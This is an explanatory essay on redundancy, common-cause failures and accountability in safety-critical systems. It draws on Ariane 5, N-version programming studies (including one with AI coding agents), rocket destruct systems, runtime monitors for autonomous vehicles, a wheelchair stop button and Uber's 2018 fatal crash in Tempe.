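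The error alone need not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required each unit to respond to any software exception (an error that interrupts a program) by reporting it, storing the details and shutting down its processor. A shutdown in flight was final because the unit could not work out the rocket's orientation again afterwards. The board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme "of only addressing random hardware failures". If a chip fails in one unit, the other is almost certainly healthy, so switching to it makes sense. But these two units had the same design mistake and were measuring the same motion, so the rule shut both down even though nothing was physically wrong with them.

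The shutdown rule looked safe because the rocket had a backup computer. Engineers would probably not program a rocket's only guidance unit to switch itself off at the first error. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates, and that engineers assume software is faulty until accepted methods show that it is correct.

A realistic ground test would have exposed the problem. The original plan for the full flight simulations included the real units, but in 1992 the project replaced them with software models, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted the technical reasons for this but thought it risky to assume that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

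### The arithmetic of shared causes

Two independent channels that each fail once in 1,000 missions will fail together once in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel. If $p$ is the chance that one channel fails and $\beta$ is the shared fraction, the chance of losing both is approximately

$$\beta p+\left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2=0.00005+0.0000009=0.0000509.$$

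That is about 51 in a million, and shared causes account for 50 of the 51. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of $\beta$ and adds a third channel, assuming that a shared cause disables all three.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels both fail, per million missions | Three channels all fail, per million missions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
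| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If 5 per cent of failures affect every channel at once, adding a third channel prevents about one loss per million missions, while cutting that shared fraction to 1 per cent prevents 40. For the error that destroyed Ariane 5, the shared fraction was effectively 100 per cent, because any trajectory that stopped one unit would stop the other. A fleet of vehicles running the same program has the same weakness.

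The shared fraction is also hard to measure. With the figures above, engineers would see one shared failure in about 20,000 missions. They need far fewer missions to learn how often a single channel fails, so a calculation that omits shared causes may match the test results perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of 50. T. Yellman's *Redundancy Killers* offers methods for estimating how much related pairs of failures reduce a system's safety.

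### Do separately written programs fail separately?

If both channels can fail together because they run the same program, an obvious remedy is to give them different ones. Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed a way to do this, called N-version programming, in the late 1970s. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority result. This works very well if the programs fail independently.

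John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 and published their full results in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for every student so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared every result with that of a program they trusted.

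The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the cases. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if failures were independent. The difference is roughly 100 standard deviations. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

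Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, considered an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work independently.

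Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the experiment had used a casual classroom process, too little testing and too small a problem, and that it had not followed proper N-version methods. They pointed to a later UCLA study of six programs in six languages, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because two quite different faults can cause failures on the same input and defeat the vote just as identical ones would. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. The study's 64-page specification had also dictated the algorithms, leaving the programmers less room to differ.

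On the statistics, Knight and Leveson have the better case. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs also found that failures were not independent, and one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it. But the original result comes from small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that diverse software was useless. In their own data, voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from about 700 in a million to 40 in a million, making the software some 17 times more reliable. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut the rate to about one in a million, judging by their individual failure rates, an improvement of more than 600 times.

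Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding tools, which ran 23 language models in total, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200-case entry test. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting still helped, though less than in the original experiment. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that voted, and about two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed.

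Using different programming languages seems to have made almost no difference. When Shape of Code counted each language separately, at least two programs failed together on 426 cases in Pascal and on 424 each in Python and Rust. There were only 429 such cases in total, so at least 416 of them must have made two or more programs fail in each of the three languages. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had thought their specification clear and blamed the programmers. Who was at fault may not matter much in practice, since a passage that most readers misunderstand will produce the same error in every version.

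It is uncertain whether different software would have saved Ariane 5. A second team might have stored the horizontal value in a larger format or protected the conversion. But it would have worked from the same specification, which left out the new trajectory and required a shutdown after any exception. Two programs that disagree can at least reveal that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its two programs gave different results. A rocket cannot stop safely half a minute after lift-off, so it would have needed a third program to settle the disagreement or a unit that kept working after an error. Switching off the alignment routine at lift-off, the board's first recommendation, would have been much simpler.

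### Many hands on one decision

The Inquiry Board's task was to find the causes, judge the tests and recommend corrections. It blamed no person or company, and wrote that the supplier of the guidance units "was only following the specification given to it". Project partners "at several contractual levels" had jointly decided which variables to protect and agreed to omit the Ariane 5 trajectory. The source code did not directly explain why three variables had no protection. The volume of documentation also obscured the assumption behind that choice from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. Reviews involving every major partner failed to catch the problem.

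ESA was formally in charge but had delegated management of the programme to CNES, as ESA's *Flight 501 failure first information* explains. In *Ariane 501* (1996), published seven weeks after the loss, ESA promised to act on all the board's recommendations. The units would no longer shut down their processors on detecting a fault, and engineers would review how the rocket handled double failures. The statement named nobody as answerable. The public received an unusually full explanation, which is a large part of accountability as Bovens defines it. But the board could not impose consequences, and the two agencies that appointed it also ran the programme.

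The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, when writing about moral responsibility in government. He argued that when many people contribute to a decision, each is still responsible as far as their actions or omissions helped to cause the outcome, unless they acted in excusable ignorance or under compulsion. By that test, a programmer working from a specification that omitted the trajectory has a reasonable excuse. The people who agreed to omit it have a weaker one, since they at least knew that the new rocket would fly differently.

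Some critics think redundancy makes this problem worse, because every extra channel brings more designers, suppliers and inspectors who can blame one another. Ariane 5 supports this only in part. Both guidance units came from one supplier and one specification, so the second unit involved no one new. The layers of contracts and reviews did add people. The reviews were also a kind of redundancy, since several groups checked the same design, and they all missed the same fault.

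Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, made a broader argument against relying on redundancy. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he asked whether adding guards to nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 might make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons why it could:

- An added part can bring a fault that disables the whole system. A fourth engine makes it less likely that an aircraft will lose all its thrust, but it also adds another engine that can catch fire. At a nuclear site, each new guard might be working for the attackers.
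- People who know that others are on duty may do less themselves. Sagan called this social shirking.
- People who feel better protected may take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

On Ariane 5, the same fault disabled both computers. The shutdown rule also resembles shirking, since each computer could shut down because the other was there, but the engineers had written this behavior into the specification.

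How much Sagan's warning should worry anyone depends on numbers that nobody has. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed this by changing one of Sagan's assumptions. Sagan's illustration started with a guard who is 75 per cent effective and took 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, protection peaks at about 84 per cent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead reduced each guard's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value, in which case protection rises above 90 per cent before declining slowly. Neither curve comes from observing real guards, and Bunn suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

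Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* supported Sagan's claims about shared faults and shirking. Overcompensation alone did not make security worse, but it left the simulated system more vulnerable to a shared fault. Because the model was built largely on Sagan's own hypotheses, it shows that they are consistent, not that guards behave this way. Ghaffarzadegan reports that Yellman, despite his own work on related failures, believed Sagan had overstated the dangers of redundancy.

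Bunn also pointed out that extra people make new safeguards possible. A site with enough guards can require two to be present at all times wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe, as the custodians of nuclear weapons do. This also suggests an answer to the worry about accountability. An organisation can give each channel its own named engineer, who must explain that channel's failures, and give each reviewer a specific check. If one person must confirm the range of every variable and another must test the unit on the real trajectory, neither can assume that the other has done both.

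Making separate people responsible for each of Ariane 5's two units would not have been enough, because the mistake was common to both. Each unit did what its specification required, so an engineer responsible for either one could have given a good account of it. Someone with the authority to demand a test or delay the launch would also have had to answer for the specification and for the claim that one unit could fail without the other. The Inquiry Board came close to asking for this when its final recommendation called for "clear cut authority and responsibility" among the partners.

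## Rocket destruct systems: how a stop command is kept independent

Ariane 5's guidance failed within a minute of launch, but its destruct system worked. Most large rockets carry such a system, called a flight termination system, which destroys the rocket or at least cuts its thrust before it can fly somewhere its wreckage could hurt people. It can only shut the rocket down and cannot steer it back on course. Because it may have to work on a rocket that is spinning, burning or without power, its designers try not to make it depend on anything the rocket needs to fly.

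### From the command to the explosion

For years the US rules on these systems were in part 417 of the federal space regulations. *Appendix D to Part 417* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2008) goes through them almost component by component. In the traditional arrangement, a stop command takes this route:

1. A safety officer on the ground watches tracking data that show where the rocket is and where it would land if its thrust stopped.
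2. If the rocket is about to cross a safety limit, the officer transmits an "arm" command and then a "destruct" command. The receivers on board ignore a destruct command unless an arm command came first.
3. Antennas on the rocket pass the signal to duplicate receivers with separate power supplies.
4. The receivers send current to detonators. On the ground, a mechanical barrier or a break in the circuit keeps stray current from firing them. The launch crew must arm the destruct system before they can arm the engines' ignition.
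5. The detonators set off charges that split the tanks of a liquid-fuelled stage, or open the casing of a solid-fuelled one so that it loses pressure and thrust.

The charges must not detonate the propellant. On a liquid-fuelled rocket, the officer must also be able to shut down the engines first, without destroying anything.

Under Appendix D, no single failure may stop the destruct system from working in flight, or set it off and endanger the public. Duplicate components must be structurally, electrically and mechanically separate, and the builder must mount them so that whatever wrecks one leaves the other working. The system must also work independently of everything else on the rocket. It may share a component only if the launch operator shows that sharing does not make it less reliable.

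Another rule bans destruct systems from containing a watchdog circuit (a device that reacts when equipment stops responding) that can shut anything down in flight. A similar kind of self-protection doomed Ariane 5, whose guidance units switched themselves off at the first software error. The appendix also bans most fuses, because a fuse protects a circuit by disconnecting it, which could stop the destruct system from working in the few seconds it has to act.

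A stage that tears loose may lose its connection to the radio receivers. If the stage could still reach a protected area, it needs its own destruct device, powered from the same stage, that fires when it detects the rocket breaking up. A separation-triggered system of this kind destroyed Ariane 5.

The system also transmits its battery voltages, signal strength and arming status by radio so that the crew can check for hidden failures before and during flight. If designers put two switches in series to prevent accidental firing, they must include a way to test each one, because otherwise a switch stuck closed would go unnoticed until the other failed too. Any automatic disarming in flight must depend on at least two different conditions, such as time and altitude.

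Appendix D also requires a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence, which allows about one failure in 1,000 attempts. To demonstrate this by testing complete systems, engineers would need $n$ successes in a row, with

$$0.999^n\le0.05.$$

The smallest such $n$ is 2,995. Destroying that many rockets in tests is impractical, so the reliability figure comes from analysis, supported by tests of the parts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires that analysis to account for single failure points and sneak circuits, which are unintended paths that current can follow.

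The ground half of the chain had to meet the same reliability target of 0.999. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, that half includes the transmitters, the power supply and the air conditioning. If each half has a reliability of exactly 0.999 and both must work, the whole chain works with a probability of about 0.998.

### Missed stops and false stops

A shutdown path can fail by not stopping the system when it should, or by stopping it when it should not. The second kind of failure ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron in May 2017. Safety officials terminated the flight about four minutes after launch because one misconfigured receiver on the ground had cut off the data they needed to track the rocket. They had little choice, since they could not tell where an untracked rocket was heading. Rocket Lab's investigation found that the rocket had been flying normally and that a contractor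 had set up the ground equipment incorrectly.

Designers can usually make one kind of failure rarer by accepting more of the other. Suppose each channel of a destruct system misses a necessary stop with probability $m=0.001$ and causes a false stop with probability $f=0.0001$ per flight. If the channels fail independently, the probabilities are:

- $m^2$ for a missed stop and $2f-f^2$ for a false one, if either of two channels can trigger the charges;
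- $2m-m^2$ and $f^2$, if both channels must agree;
- $3m^2-2m^3$ and $3f^2-2f^3$, if any two of three must agree.

A missed stop matters only on a flight that needs stopping, but a false stop can ruin any other flight. The last two columns of the table assume that one flight in 50 needs stopping.

| Arrangement | Missed stop, when needed | False stop, per flight | Missed stops per million flights | False stops per million flights |
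|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 98 |
| Either of two | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5,000 | 0.02 | 196 |
| Both of two | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 million | 40 | 0.01 |
| Two of three | 3 in 1 million | 3 in 100 million | 0.06 | 0.03 |

For a rocket with nobody on board, letting either channel act is defensible, because a false stop normally destroys only a rocket and a satellite, while a missed one might kill people. But this arrangement would break the single-failure rule if one faulty channel could fire the charges near the launch site. Designers can solve this by giving each channel two switches in series. If every switch has the error rates above, the four switches together miss about 4 stops in a million and fire wrongly on about 2 flights in 100 million. That is roughly as good as requiring two of three channels to agree, and it avoids a separate vote counter,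 which would be in series with all three channels and could become a single point of failure itself.

As with Ariane 5's two computers, a cause that all the channels shared would undo most of the benefit of having several.

False stops will matter more as launches become more frequent. The FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. If each flight carried an either-of-two system with the error rates above, about two a year would be stopped by mistake.

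### From a safety officer to onboard rules

For most of the history of spaceflight, a person sent the destruct command. When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, its two boosters flew on, and an Air Force officer destroyed them about 110 seconds after launch. Since 2017, SpaceX's Falcon 9 has flown with an onboard system that decides whether to destroy the rocket.

An autonomous flight safety system has its own navigation sensors and computers. The computers continuously calculate where the rocket is and where it would land if it lost thrust, and they check the results against rules that engineers loaded before the flight. One rule might trigger destruction if the predicted landing point crosses a line near a coast. Another might trigger it if the system has gone without valid tracking data for as long as the rocket would need to reach a populated area. *FTS Commonality*, a technical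 standard for US test ranges, now has a section on the autonomous unit alongside those on receivers, batteries and charges.

Moving the destruct decision on board removes the need for a radio link and ground station, which prevents the sort of mistake that ended Rocket Lab's flight. It also removes the last person who might notice that a rule did not fit the situation. It is hard to say how much that person contributed, because safety officers also followed written rules and had only seconds to apply them.

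The US rules have also become less prescriptive. The FAA (2026) announced in March that all launch and reentry licensing would come under part 450, which replaces four older rules. A circular in the Federal Register (2025) explains how reliable a flight safety system must be if the operator relies on ending the flight to protect the public. The operator takes each reasonably foreseeable failure, assumes it has happened, and calculates the average number of casualties in areas the operator does not control. If any failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average, the system must be highly reliable. For an average between 0.001 and 0.01, a system of reduced reliability is enough. Because the calculation assumes the failure has happened, an operator cannot avoid the requirement by arguing that its rocket seldom fails.

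A highly reliable destruct system must still reach a reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. For less reliable destruct systems, and for most other safety-critical systems, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation* requires a design in which no credible fault raises the risk to the public above its normal level. This gives operators more freedom than Appendix D did, but also leaves more room for dispute, because somebody has to decide which faults are credible.

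Responsibility for the onboard rules starts with the launch company. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) explains that a licence applicant must identify every computing item that matters for safety and set requirements for each according to how critical it is. The FAA reviews the application before deciding whether to grant the licence. After a flight with a human officer, investigators could ask one person why he had sent the command when he did. With onboard rules, they can ask engineers who had months to think about the decision and should have left a written analysis. These engineers could also have changed the rule, so accountability and power are better matched here than in the prosecution of Boeing's Mark Forkner. However, the FAA approves the safety case before the flight and judges the company after a failure, so it is partly judging its own approval.

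On 5 November 2026 the FAA proposed conditions under which operators could disable the abort function during part of a flight and reactivate it later, AVweb reported. Another proposal would clarify when an operator must abort. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley, gives 9 December as the deadline for comments and says that a larger overhaul will follow in 2027. Disabling the function could prevent false stops in phases when an abort would protect nobody. But it may also leave the function off when someone needs it, which is why Appendix D required two separate conditions before any automatic disarming.

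### Starship's late break-up

SpaceX's Starship triggered its autonomous destruct system on its first full flight, on 20 April 2023. According to SpaceX, leaking propellant caused fires at the base of the booster, which eventually cut the connection to the rocket's primary flight computer. The booster could no longer control most of its engines, and the rocket lost height and began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico. The destruct system still issued its command automatically, and SpaceX said that all the detonators fired as expected.

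But Starship did not break up straight away. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds and said the system had taken far too long to rupture the tanks. A rocket travelling at 500 metres a second would cover 20 kilometres in that time. Starship was over water, and the FAA received no reports of injuries or damage to public property.

In effect, the stop failed at first and succeeded late. More channels or a better vote would not have helped, because the sensors, logic and detonators all worked. The problem was the explosion's effect on the tanks, which was common to every channel. The old rules had a similar gap in one place. Appendix D limited the system's response time, but measured it from receiving the destruct command to sending the output that fires the charges. A system could meet that limit and still leave the rocket in one piece for another 40 seconds,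 although it would then violate the separate requirement to end the rocket's thrust and disperse its propellant.

The FAA closed the investigation in September 2023, citing several root causes and 63 corrective actions. These included changes to prevent leaks and fires, a stronger launch pad, and more analysis and testing of safety-critical systems, including the autonomous flight safety system. SpaceX said it had enhanced and requalified the destruct system. On the second flight, that November, a fire cut communication between the upper stage's flight computers, and the autonomous system destroyed the stage. This is encouraging, but one success is very little evidence that the system meets the requirement to fail no more than once in 1,000 times.

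SpaceX led the investigation under FAA oversight. The company was accountable to the FAA, which could refuse to let Starship fly again and withheld permission until November. But the FAA did not release the report, because it contained confidential and export-controlled information, so outsiders cannot check why the analysis before the flight overestimated the effect of the charges.

### Monitors that hand over control

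Engineers use a gentler version of the same idea in ground vehicles, where a monitor takes control away from a program they cannot fully trust. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pioneered this approach with a design called Simplex, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. When the system nears an unsafe condition, the monitor switches to the simple controller.

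Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper with Sha among its authors, set out what such a guarantee requires:

- If the checker approves an action, the action really is safe.
- The vehicle starts in a safe region, and from anywhere in that region the simple controller can find a safe action that keeps the vehicle inside it.
- The safety software operates only under the conditions for which these two statements hold.

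The proof is then short, because the vehicle carries out either an action the checker has approved or the simple controller's own safe action, both of which are safe. The complex controller can no longer cause an accident by itself, but a mistake by the checker can, so the switching logic is the critical part. The design is still worthwhile if the checker is small enough to verify and the complex controller is not.

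The first condition guards only against missed stops. A checker that rejected every proposal would satisfy it, but the car would never move. An earlier version, Perception Simplex, had a milder form of this problem. It used a laser scanner and an algorithm that was certain to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle's height was at least $kx+b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the equipment. If $k$ were 0.01 and $b$ were 20 centimetres, for example, the algorithm would be certain to detect anything at least half a metre high at 30 metres. This limit determines how fast the car can safely go. The monitor's only response was a full stop, and Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that such caution can slow a car considerably even when its machine learning is working properly. A full stop in traffic can also be dangerous.

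The new design first lets the complex controller propose another action within the safety limits. It also lets the safety layer use some results from the machine-learning layer, which certification standards normally prohibit. Lane detection qualifies because it neither sends data to the main obstacle detector nor depends on it. But two functions that are independent by this definition can still use the same sensors. A dirty camera could cause errors in both, so the lack of a software connection does not by itself rule out a common-cause failure.

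If a car has several ways of perceiving the road, its monitor also has to choose which one to use. In Aslam, Habib and colleagues' *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), several AI models run side by side, and a voter discards any whose results differ too much from the rest. A second monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the car switches to a simpler method that fits shapes such as rectangles and cylinders to groups of laser points. Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors on vehicles. Both send their alarms to the same component, which carries out the response, so neither alarm is of much use if that component fails.

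Monitors of this kind usually need a threshold, and changing it reduces one type of failure but increases the other. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a neighbouring car that may be about to cut in. The automated car might treat the manoeuvre as certain once its estimated probability passes 95 per cent. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent would reduce unnecessary braking but delay some necessary braking. At any threshold, a fallback that depends on detecting a fault will not respond to faults that go undetected.

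### A stop button that still needs a computer

Even a stop button can be hard to make independent. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, describe a prototype for a wheelchair that a helper drives over the internet, intended for people who cannot use a joystick. A main computer handles the cameras, laser scanner and internet connection, while a separate microcontroller drives the motors. The emergency button has the highest priority, followed by the onboard sensing, which may stop the chair but never move it, then the occupant's joystick, and finally the remote helper.

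Unlike the warehouse truck's button, this one bypasses the main computer, but it still relies on the microcontroller's software to stop the motors. If the microcontroller freezes with its output set to run the motors, pressing the button does nothing. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this and list a hardwired power cut as future work. The microcontroller also shares power and wiring with the main computer.

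Another safeguard covers a crash of the main computer, which is meant to send the microcontroller a signal every tenth of a second. If no signal arrives for half a second, the microcontroller should put the motors in neutral, and a second later it should apply the brake. The laser scanner should also halt the chair when an obstacle comes within 50 centimetres, but the scanner's readings go through the main computer. If that computer froze when the chair was 50 centimetres from a wall and moving at one metre a second, a slow walking pace, the chair would reach the wall at about the moment its motors went into neutral.

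This timeout is a watchdog, the kind of device that Appendix D bans from switching off a destruct system in flight. Both choices make sense, because it is usually safer for a wheelchair to stop when it loses contact with its computer, while a destruct system is safer if the rest of it can still fire when one part malfunctions.

Much of the wheelchair's protection exists only as a specification. Chandra and colleagues tested the sensors, including 2,025 laser scans under conditions such as mist, dust and a partly blocked scanner, but they had not tested most of the responses to faults. The prototype is also a small model with 12-volt motors, so it cannot show how a full-sized chair would brake. They identify the untested responses in their list of faults, so anyone who sold a finished version would find it difficult to claim ignorance of the gaps.

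If the button directly opened a switch in the motors' power supply, shutdown would no longer depend on the microcontroller, provided that the brake could hold the chair without power. The switch could stick closed, so a designer might put two in series so that either one could stop the chair. This would make a missed stop much rarer but a false stop about twice as likely, which could be dangerous for someone halfway across a road.

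## Uber's test car in Tempe: one person as the only override

The operator of an Uber self-driving test car had a better override than the wheelchair's stop button. She could take control immediately by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. But on the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the only person who could override the car, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down at her phone. The car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. This was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car.

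### From detection to impact

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an automated driving system that used radars, cameras and a lidar (a laser scanner) on the roof. The car was following a fixed test route at about 44 miles an hour when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The sensors were working, but the software failed to predict her path.

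The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from the typical goal for its type. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the previous positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, labelled "other", and treated them as stationary. It also didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road if they were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

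| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
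| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require the car to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared or its braking to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

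The limits that defined an emergency also capped the system's braking response. If a hazard already needed more braking than the system was allowed to use, it would normally need even more a second later, so the system would brake hard only if the danger had eased by then, for instance because the pedestrian had stepped back.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. At the permitted rate, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and she was 1.2 seconds away. In that time the car would have lost about

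$$\tfrac12\times5\times1.2^2=3.6\ \text{metres per second},$$

or 8 miles an hour, and hit her at about 35 miles an hour. It actually hit her at 39. Vasquez had looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. The company simulated the crash with the new version and told the NTSB that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian.

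### How the other safeguards went

Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere, and that the brake module had no way to prioritize commands from two systems.

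Volvo simulated the crash with its pedestrian braking switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 miles an hour, the top speed at which the braking was meant to work. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and the Volvo either stopped in time or slowed down significantly.

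Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority. It then left Volvo's system on. Volvo's system, which was already in the car, could therefore have served as a second, largely independent safeguard earlier.

Uber also removed a safeguard in the autumn of 2017, when it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The second person had sat beside the driver and recorded unusual events on a laptop while the driver watched the road. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars with the same staff. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The second person was not a full backup, because their main job had not been to watch for hazards. But they might have noticed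 Herzberg, and would almost certainly have noticed a driver watching television.

Uber could also have checked on its operators through the driver-facing camera in every car, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, so Uber knew that some operators used their phones while driving. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

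Arizona also relied on the operator. An order its governor signed less than three weeks before the crash required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition. Companies with an operator in the car did not have to submit a declaration, so Uber had not submitted one.

Most of these decisions had a plausible reason on their own. Volvo's braking might have interfered with Uber's system, sudden braking might have caused other crashes, and the tablet made it easier to record events. But each decision also left the operator to make up for what it removed, and nobody at Uber was specifically responsible for assessing the combined risk. Its self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

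### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It attributed three contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture: weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote separately that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

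Uber had to explain itself to the NTSB in detail, and it changed many of its practices as a result. But the board could not penalise anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil damages cases.

Prosecutors had the power to charge Uber. The case went to Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County, because prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest. In March 2019 she announced that she had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but she did not explain why. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) pointed out that Vasquez, the safety driver, could still face a manslaughter charge.

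A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and the charge became public in September 2020. According to KTNV, it carried a minimum of one year in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The Independent reported that Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

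Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Tempe operation that May. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and in 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). But because of the settlement and the backup driver's guilty plea, nobody from Uber had to explain to a jury why the cars ran with Volvo's automatic braking turned off and one operator on board.

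### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology in the same way. When the system fails, the operator "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" despite having had limited control over it, and the technology keeps its reputation. This can happen by accident or by design. Elish (2016) posted a first version of the paper two years before the Tempe crash, so she did not devise the idea to fit Vasquez's case.

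Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as intended, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level. They wrongly concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

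Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed it mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but objects to treating their mistakes as the whole explanation, because other people had designed a control room that misled the operators, cut corners on valve testing and kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe.

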